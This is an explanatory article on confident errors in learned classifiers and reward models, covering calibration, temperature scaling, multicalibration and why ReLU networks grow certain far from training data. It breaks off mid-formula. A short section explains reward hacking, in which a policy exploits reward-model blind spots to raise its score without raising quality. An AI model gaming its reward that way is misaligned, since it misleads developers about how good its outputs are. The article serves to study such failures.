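# Confident errors and unknown unknowns in learned classifiers and reward models

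## What confident errors and unknown unknowns are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a photograph as a cat or a dog, or a web page as hateful or harmless. Developers collect examples that people have labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Most classifiers return a probability with each answer, which users tend to read as a measure of how reliable the answer is. A *confident error* is a wrong answer whose probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. To the user, it looks the same as a correct answer with the same probability. Researchers who look for such errors call them unknown unknowns.

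### From scores to confidence

Most modern classifiers are neural networks. For each input the network computes one raw score per class, which engineers call a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed range, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes that probability as the network's confidence. Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the network predicts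 "cat" with a confidence of 0.936.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change the output. It divides all the probability among the listed classes, so the three numbers still add up to one when the same network is shown a photograph of a lorry. If the logit for "cat" leads the others by the same margins as before, the output is again "cat" at 0.936, because the formula has no "none of these" option.

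A classifier's softmax probability is primarily a comparison between the listed classes. Whether it also matches how often the classifier is right has to be tested. In a calibrated classifier the two match, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, as Guo and colleagues put it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the largest softmax probability as a simple detector of wrong answers, against which better detectors could be measured, but warned that this probability is a misleading proxy for confidence when viewed in isolation.

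### Known and unknown unknowns

The terms *known unknown* and *unknown unknown* come from a remark by the American politician Donald Rumsfeld, who distinguished the things we know we do not know from the things we do not know we do not know. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, applied them to predictive models. Their running example is a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. When the classifier is unsure about a page and gets it wrong, the error is a known unknown, because the firm could already see that the classifier's confidence was low. An unknown unknown is an error made with near certainty, such as classifying a plainly hateful page as harmless. Rare kinds of hate speech are likely to cause these errors. Attenberg and colleagues give the real example of hatred of dwarves, which a system's designers may overlook because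 it is so uncommon.

These errors are awkward because often nobody reports them. A customer will tell the bank about a fraudulent card payment it missed, but a firm that misses a hateful page will usually hear nothing.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, give the idea a form that anyone with the true labels can check. An input $x$ is an unknown unknown of a model $M$ if

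$$M(x) \neq y_x \quad \text{and} \quad c_x > \tau,$$

where $y_x$ is the true class, $c_x$ the model's confidence and $\tau$ the threshold. They also draw a picture of where the two sorts of error sit. Low-confidence errors lie near the decision boundary, the frontier at which the model switches from one class to the other. Unknown unknowns can lie deep inside the territory of the wrong class, often bunched together in what they call a blind spot. The definition is relative to $\tau$, of course. An error with a confidence of 0.92 is an unknown unknown if the threshold is 0.9 and a known unknown if it is 0.95.

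The term "unknown unknowns" is still slightly ambiguous. Attenberg and colleagues write that unknown unknowns become known unknowns once people have found them, although the model's confidence in them has not changed, so "known" there refers to what the firm knows. Bansal and Weld note that Thomas Dietterich used the same phrase for errors that arise from aspects of the world nobody modelled, a definition that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Later work on discovery has mostly used the model's confidence as the test. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, define both terms that way, and so does Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, which announced a public contest to find such examples.

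### Why practice leans on low confidence

Many of the tools that people build around classifiers assume that errors come with low confidence. The oldest is the reject option, which lets a model decline to answer. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. In its most common form, a second component, the rejector, withholds any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold, and the case can then go to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease and should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

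Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs a hospital ten times as much as a doctor's second look. Referring a case to the doctor then saves money on average whenever the chance of error is greater than one in ten, so the confidence threshold should be 0.9. This threshold is right only if predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct nine times in ten. A confident error scores above the threshold, so the system keeps a case it should have referred. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise note that a rejector based on the predictor's confidence depends heavily on the quality of that confidence measure. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies thresholds for human oversight and finds that practitioners still lack guidance on how to set them.

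Active learning, a family of methods for deciding which unlabelled examples are worth paying a person to label, also tends to favour uncertain examples. Many of these methods pick the examples on which the model is least certain, which helps improve the model because it learns a good deal from near misses. They are poorly suited to finding unknown unknowns, however, because they give the model's confident errors the lowest priority. Attenberg and colleagues complain that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look".

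One way to catch confident errors is to filter inputs without using the classifier's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe rejectors that run before the classifier and turn away any input too unlike the training data. Such a filter can stop some confident errors, but it measures only resemblance to the training data, so it misses confident errors on ordinary-looking inputs.

The other approach is to check a random sample by hand. This treats confident and unconfident predictions alike, but it can be very slow. Attenberg and colleagues give an example in which one web page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier errs on 5% of each class. An inspector would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had missed, and about 1,000 of those pages would be harmless ones it had wrongly flagged.

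### Kinds of uncertainty, and signals of it

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) gives measurement noise as an example and adds that collecting more data does not reduce it. Human labels can also be a source. If careful raters disagree about whether a sarcastic page is hateful, collecting a thousand more pages like it will not make them agree. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A classifier trained on only three Welsh pages has high epistemic uncertainty about Welsh, and training it on more Welsh pages would reduce that uncertainty.

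A model's ignorance does the most harm under *distribution shift*, when the inputs it receives differ from those it learned from. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, all the dogs in the training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may learn to rely on it and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The error is epistemic, because training on photographs of white dogs would have prevented it, but the model's confidence score doesn't reflect this lack of knowledge.

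A single network's softmax output is therefore a weak guide to what the network has failed to learn, so engineers have looked for other warnings. The most common is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a set of models trained for the same task. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the members may differ in architecture, parameters or training data, and how the spread of their answers is used to measure uncertainty. If half the members call an animal a cat and half call it a dog, a person should check the image. But if every member was trained on photographs of black dogs and pale cats, they may all have learned to classify by colour, and they will then agree that a white dog is a cat.

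Low confidence, disagreement within an ensemble and distance from the training data are *uncertainty signals*, numbers meant to warn of error. An *unflagged error* is one that none of the signals in use warns about. Unflagged errors are a narrower category than confident errors, since an ensemble may flag a mistake that a single model makes with full confidence.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

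People usually quote a classifier's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right, but accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors are confident. Finding confident errors requires checking both whether each prediction is right and whether its confidence clears the threshold. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each make 1,000 predictions, with the threshold at 0.9.

| | Model A | Model B |
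|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 800 | 740 |
| Confident and wrong | 10 | 70 |
| Unsure and right | 100 | 160 |
| Unsure and wrong | 90 | 30 |

Both models are right 900 times out of 1,000, so both have an accuracy of 90%. Both are unsure 190 times, so they send the same number of predictions to a human reviewer. If the reviewer corrects every error in those predictions, Model A's system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 and Model B's makes 70. Among the predictions that nobody checks, about 1 in 80 is wrong for Model A and about 1 in 12 for Model B.

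Raising the threshold would send some of Model B's 70 errors to the reviewer, along with many correct predictions. How many errors it would send depends on the model's confidence in them, and no threshold would catch an error made with a confidence of 1.

### Reward models and policies

A *reward model* is a learned scorer that developers use to shape the behaviour of another model. For a chatbot, a person or another AI system compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model learns from many thousands of these preference pairs to give the preferred response the higher score. The difference between the two scores is the *reward margin*, which a standard formula converts into the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. The chatbot is called the *policy*. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher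 scores, and the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An alternative, *best-of-n* sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods use the reward model's score in place of human judgement. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy learns to raise the score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure.

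The same four cells apply to reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives each response a range of plausible scores and counts a comparison as confident when the two ranges do not overlap. It includes a small example of how easily a summary score can hide confident errors. Two reward models each judge 110 pairs and get 100 right, but one makes 2 confident errors and the other makes 5. A score that takes the share of right answers that are confident and subtracts the share of wrong answers that are confident gives both models 0.2. *RewardUQ* prefers a blended score for its own experiments, which gives the model with 5 confident errors about 0.52 and the other about 0.33, because the first is confident far more often when it is right. That may be a fair trade for some purposes, but less clearly so if something is searching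 for the confident errors.

Two questions follow: why some errors trigger no uncertainty signal, and whether a policy finds such errors in the reward model as it raises its score. An answer about classifiers does not settle the matter for reward models, because the two receive their inputs differently. A classifier's inputs are generally not selected for where it fails, so a blind spot that covers one input in a million causes an error about once in a million inputs. A reward model's inputs come from a policy being trained to score well, so if responses in the blind spot score well, training will push the policy towards them.

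## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves out

One way to deal with confident errors is to calibrate the classifier, often by adjusting a single number. Calibration makes a threshold such as the hospital's meaningful on average, but it doesn't show which confident predictions are wrong, and it can fail when the inputs change.

### Definition and measurement

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the class a classifier predicts, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues call the classifier perfectly calibrated if

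$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1].$$

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with that confidence are right. This condition covers only the class the model picks. A stricter version also requires the probabilities of all the other classes to match their frequencies, but most measurements use the weaker one.

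Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the definition directly. Researchers instead sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

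Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Take a hypothetical classifier that makes 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
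| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.084. The bottom row is the most relevant to confident errors. Its average confidence of 0.98 implies only 10 wrong predictions, but 50 are wrong. The ECE combines this row with the others, so it doesn't show that gap separately.

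A model can also easily get a low ECE without its confidence being useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can score perfectly by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. If people click on a quarter of all adverts, a model that always answers "no click" with 0.75 confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

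Binning can also bias the ECE. Bins with few predictions push it up because their accuracy varies by chance, while wide bins can push it down because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of bins could decide whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

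### Temperature scaling and later measurements

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues tested larger networks on photographs and documents in 2017 and found an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 on most datasets. The ECE was 0.165 for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An older five-layer network had an ECE of 0.049 on the same images, though it was less accurate.

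Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. During one phase of training on CIFAR-100, a network got better at choosing classes but worse at giving probabilities, as its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images rose.

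The repair that worked best was *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T = 2$, the "cat" probability for the photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0 falls from 0.936 to 0.736. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held back from training, without changing the rest of the network. The predicted class stays the same, so the accuracy does too. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, instead raised it to 0.255 because it overfitted the 5,000 images used to tune it. The idea of temperature scaling is older than Guo and colleagues realised. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro,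 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same scaling to test whether the probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated.

Guo and colleagues warned that networks were becoming more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Some of the newest designs, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated, and they kept their advantage after temperature scaling. Neither model size nor the amount of training data fully explained the difference, so the team suspected that architecture contributed.

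Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report that recent image models tend to be underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and had an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence because it sends too many cases to a human reviewer instead of too few, but it describes a model's average behavior, and an underconfident model can still make some errors at 0.99 confidence.

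Language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning or when they reason step by step, according to Mattei and Loureiro, who cite work by Nakkiran and colleagues. Developers therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy or age and have to measure it.

### The errors inside the average

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.99, and 100 of them are wrong. Its accuracy is 99%, so it is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The ECE is the same whether the errors are scattered at random or concentrated in one kind of input. For example, the inputs could be web pages, and the 100 errors could be the only 100 pages in Welsh. The classifier would then have an accuracy of 0% on Welsh pages, despite its confidence of 0.99.

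Statisticians call the loss from this kind of hidden variation the *grouping loss*. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) explains that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give confidence scores far from the true probabilities for certain types of question. In *Beyond calibration* (2022), Perez-Lebel and colleagues set out a way to estimate the loss and give examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers with a high grouping loss. They also found the loss in real vision and text classifiers.

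For squared error, the grouping loss is the variance in the true chance of being right among inputs with the same confidence. If every page really has a 99% chance of a right answer, the variance is zero. In the Welsh case, the chance is 1 for 9,900 pages and 0 for 100, so the variance is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The grouping loss differs between the two cases, but a developer could easily dismiss the difference because it is small when only 100 of the 10,000 pages are affected.

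This also complicates the search for unknown unknowns. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to counting every error above a confidence threshold as a discovery. A model that is 80% confident should be wrong one time in five, so finding errors at that rate reveals nothing new about it. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, divide the number of errors a search finds by the number that the confidences imply. If an inspector checks 100 pages at random in the Welsh example, the expected ratio is 1. If she checks the 100 Welsh pages instead, she finds 100 errors where the confidences imply one, so the ratio is 100.

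Bennette and colleagues applied temperature scaling to all their classifiers before searching, so that poor calibration could not explain their results. Their search still found errors at a higher rate than the confidences implied. They searched predictions with a confidence above 0.65, which is a low threshold for "confident". They note that a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a model is overconfident in general, because a search doesn't sample at random. In the Welsh example, for instance, the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the ratio is still 100.

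### Calibration within groups

The natural reply is to demand calibration within groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this demand, *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They consider yes-or-no events, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability for input $x$. Leaving aside an allowance for a small fraction of exceptions, a predictor is multicalibrated on a collection of groups $\mathcal{C}$ if

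$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - v \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every predicted value $v$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. To apply this to confidence, let the event be "the classifier's answer is right".

A simple procedure achieves this by repeated correction. It finds a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than $\alpha$, shifts the prediction for those inputs by the gap, and repeats. If those inputs make up a fraction $m$ of the total and the gap is $g$, the correction lowers the mean squared error by $mg^2$. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. In the web-page example, Welsh pages are 1% of the total and the gap is 0.99. One correction lowers the confidence on those pages from 0.99 to 0 and removes nearly all of the squared error.

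The groups can overlap, and the collection may consist of every group that some family of simple rules can pick out from the input's features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the rules that describe the groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes that users can use such a predictor to make near-optimal decisions under many ways of weighing mistakes.

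However, the groups must be definable from the available features. A hospital might have two scanners, one of which produces misleading images, with nothing in the image or the patient's record to show which scanner was used. Two patients with identical data would then receive identical confidence, even if they were scanned on different machines, and no correction based on that data could separate them. Groups can also be missed when the data distinguishes them but the chosen family of rules does not. For example, rules that use only a page's language and length will not pick out pages about dwarves.

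The other difficulty is that random samples contain few examples from rare groups. A sample of 10,000 labelled pages holds about 100 from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and about one from a group that makes up 0.01%. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* cites a recent result for finite collections, in which the number of labels needed grows roughly as the cube of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about a thousand times as many labels. The number of groups matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the bound. The paper also shows that estimating an existing predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a new multicalibrated predictor, which makes it difficult to audit a purchased classifier.

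### The order of predictions by confidence

Multicalibration needs labels from many groups, so most developers settle for temperature scaling. With two classes, it can't change which predictions are the most confident. Let $\Delta$ be the lead of the larger logit over the smaller. The confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$c_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}},$$

and for any $T$ a larger lead gives a higher confidence. Suppose a wrong answer has a lead of 6 and a right answer a lead of 3. Their confidences are 0.998 and 0.953. At $T = 2$ they become 0.953 and 0.818, and the wrong answer is still ahead.

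Scaling reduces the number of errors above a fixed threshold, but only as raising the threshold would. At $T = 2$, a prediction needs a lead of about 4.4 to reach a confidence of 0.9, and the same lead gave a confidence of 0.988 before scaling. A hospital that scales with $T = 2$ and keeps its threshold at 0.9 therefore refers the same cases as one that leaves the classifier alone and raises the threshold to 0.988. If either hospital raised its threshold further, it would refer the errors with the largest leads last.

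*Safety-Flag* (2026) finds the same limit of calibration in language models that moderate content. The models are overconfident, and a single fitted temperature corrects this, but the rates of missed and falsely flagged items stay the same. So does the error rate among automated decisions at each level of automation. The study concludes that developers must evaluate calibration separately from how well confidence ranks errors. The ranking did depend on the source of the confidence. For all six models, the probabilities assigned to output tokens ranked errors better than the confidence stated in words or the agreement between repeated answers.

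*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The best temperature for one model's stated confidence was about 47.9, which reduced the range of confidences from 0.5–1.0 to about 0.50–0.62 without changing their order. After this rescaling, a hospital using a threshold of 0.9 would refer every question to a doctor.

Minderer and colleagues reached a related conclusion by assigning penalties to errors. They compared a more accurate image model with a better calibrated one from the same family, letting each decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

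With three or more classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for any one input. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only rescaling linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. But it can change the order of confidence between inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three classes. One input has the logits −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T = 1$ the first is more confident, by 0.576 to 0.512. At $T = 3$ the second is more confident, by 0.428 to 0.411. A higher temperature shifts probability toward lower-scoring classes. The first input has two of these at a moderate distance from the top class, while the second has one close rival that had little left to gain.

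It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* predicts a useful reordering for only a vanishingly small share of inputs. That may be too strong for classifiers with many classes. For example, two predictions among 100 classes might both be at 0.99, one with the remaining 0.01 on a single rival and the other with it spread evenly over all 99. At $T = 2$ the first falls to 0.91 and the second to 0.50. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) did find a practical benefit from reordering. Its method returns a set of possible labels for each input, and temperature scaling made the sets smaller. Those sets depend on the runner-up classes as well as the top one, so the benefit is only indirect evidence about confident errors. The effect of temperature depends on how the leftover probability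 is spread, and a confident error may have it concentrated on one rival or spread over many.

### When the inputs change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used for training, for fitting the temperature and for testing all came from the same distribution. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and on ImageNet, and fitted the temperature on ordinary images. They then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five intensities each. A third classifier predicted clicks on adverts from the Criteo dataset, and for that one they replaced a growing share of the categorical data with random values. Across the shifted test sets, the ECE came out as follows:

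| Data | Temperature scaling | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | No | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | No | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Criteo | Yes | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |

Temperature scaling helped on images, but the ECE was still at least 0.180 on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. It made results worse on the advert data. Ensembles of ten networks did better on images, with an upper-quartile ECE of 0.110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 on ImageNet.

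In a test on bacterial DNA, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria had to classify a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes, for which no available answer was right. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

Later image models stay better calibrated under distribution shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration of the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer worsened more slowly as corruption increased, and that the architectures with the best calibration on ordinary images tended to stay well calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Hekler and colleagues found that on ImageNet-V2, a freshly collected test set, the ECE of the newest models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Part of this is luck, because distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which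 can bring an underconfident model closer to calibration.

Calibrating such a model on ordinary images removes that room. At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models, by 0.018 and 0.034. The more elaborate methods that Hekler and colleagues tried on EVA also worsened its calibration.

Most of these tests used artificial corruption. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner in mammography or of staining method in tissue samples. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones. For single models, the most effective step was to add a small number of unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration set. But better calibration under shift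 often came with worse calibration on ordinary inputs, so a developer has to decide how much calibration on current data to give up to prepare for a shift that may not happen.

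## Why ReLU networks become certain far from their training data

ReLU networks are a very common type of neural network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when they are used as classifiers, their confidence rises towards 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The proof is short, and it also shows why rescaling the confidence afterwards can't solve the problem.

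### Networks made of linear pieces

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a function to the total. In many image classifiers that function is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For any given input, a ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so its logits change at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. This makes the logits an affine function of the input. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns of on and off. These patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with one affine function in each, so the whole network is *piecewise affine*. Each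 region has flat sides and is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hein and colleagues note that the same description fits networks with convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

Take a hypothetical classifier that tells apples from cherries by weight alone. Let $x$ be the weight in hundreds of grams, and let the logits be

$$f_{\text{apple}}(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad f_{\text{cherry}}(x) = 0.5.$$

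The slope of the apple logit changes only at 0 and 0.5. Beyond 0.5 the apple logit leads by $2x - 1$, so the confidence in "apple" is $1/(1 + e^{-(2x-1)})$. This confidence is 0.731 for a fruit of 100 grams, 0.993 for one of 300 grams, and about six billionths below 1 for a one-kilogram melon. If the heaviest fruit in the training data was an apple of 150 grams, the classifier is more confident that the melon is an apple than it is about any apple it was trained on.

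### The theorem and its proof

Hein and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 extends this to any number of features and classes. Suppose a ReLU network has the regions $Q_1, \dots, Q_R$ and that its logits in region $Q_l$ are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$. Row $k$ of the matrix $V^l$ holds the rates at which the logit of class $k$ changes with each feature. If none of these matrices has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ behaves as follows:

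$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows without limit.}$$

Multiplying $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. For almost every $x$ and any confidence level below 1, the network reaches that level at some multiple of $x$. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have no volume, just as a line has no area.

The proof begins by showing that the ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so if the ray left a region and later returned, the segment between the points where it left and returned would also lie in that region, contradicting the assumption that it had left. The ray therefore passes through each region at most once, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stop changing region.

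In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of the region's matrix and $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is its dot product with $x$. As $\alpha$ grows, the logit changes at the constant rate $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the highest rate. Two classes can have the same rate only if $x$ is orthogonal to the difference between their rows. Since the rows differ, these inputs lie on a hyperplane, which has zero volume, and there are finitely many such hyperplanes.

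The confidence in class $k^*$ is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x \rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

Each inner product in the sum is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, whatever the constants are, and the confidence tends to 1. The argument doesn't depend on where the ray starts, so it also holds for a ray that starts at a training image and goes in a random direction.

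The condition on the rows excludes regions where two logits change at exactly the same rate. The fruit classifier has such a region at negative weights, where both logits are constant and the confidence in "cherry" stays at 0.622. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine that a normally trained network would have identical rows unless its output were constant. Forcing the rows to be identical in all the outermost regions would be one solution, but they consider how training could do this a completely open question.

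The theorem covers only the network's confidence, so a confident answer far from the training data can still be correct. For example, the network would correctly classify an extremely large apple with confidence near 1. But most inputs far from the training data belong to none of the listed classes, so any confident answer for them is wrong.

This overconfidence also depends on the architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of results like this one, and distinguishes arguments about what a network can represent, which include the linear-regions argument, from arguments about what training converges to. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that networks with layer normalisation avoid the problem, because it rescales the activations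 separately for each input and so keeps the logits within fixed bounds. Batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded on the training data, but not necessarily on new inputs.

Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. With two classes, a logit difference of 10 gives the favoured class a probability of 0.99995. Many language models use layer normalisation or something similar, so the theorem may not carry over to reward models built from them.

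### Why adjusting the output does not help

Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves the apple logit's lead to $x - 0.5$, but the confidence that the melon is an apple falls only to 0.99993. At a higher temperature, confidence reaches a given level farther out, at a distance roughly proportional to $T$, but it still approaches 1 for every $T$. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 received noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. Their mean confidence was 98.7% without temperature scaling and 98.4% with it.

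A reject option based on confidence works no better, because the network assigns its highest confidence to inputs far from the training data. If a hospital raised its confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.999, it would refer many more ordinary patients to a doctor but still accept the diagnosis for a scan from a broken machine, provided the scan was far enough from the training data.

Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. The theorem supports this for confidence, but the logits can help identify some of them. The apple logit never led by more than 2 on the training data, but it leads by 19 on the melon. A rule that flagged unusually large leads would catch the melon but miss any input that reached high confidence with an ordinary lead.

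Not every classifier has the problem. In a *radial basis function* (RBF) network, each training example $x_l$ contributes to the score of each class, and its contribution fades with distance:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how quickly the contribution fades. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the softmax gives every class about the same probability. Theorem 3.2 gives a distance at which this happens. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $\alpha$ be the largest total difference between the weights $\alpha_{kl}$ of any two classes. If

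$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left( \frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)} \right),$$

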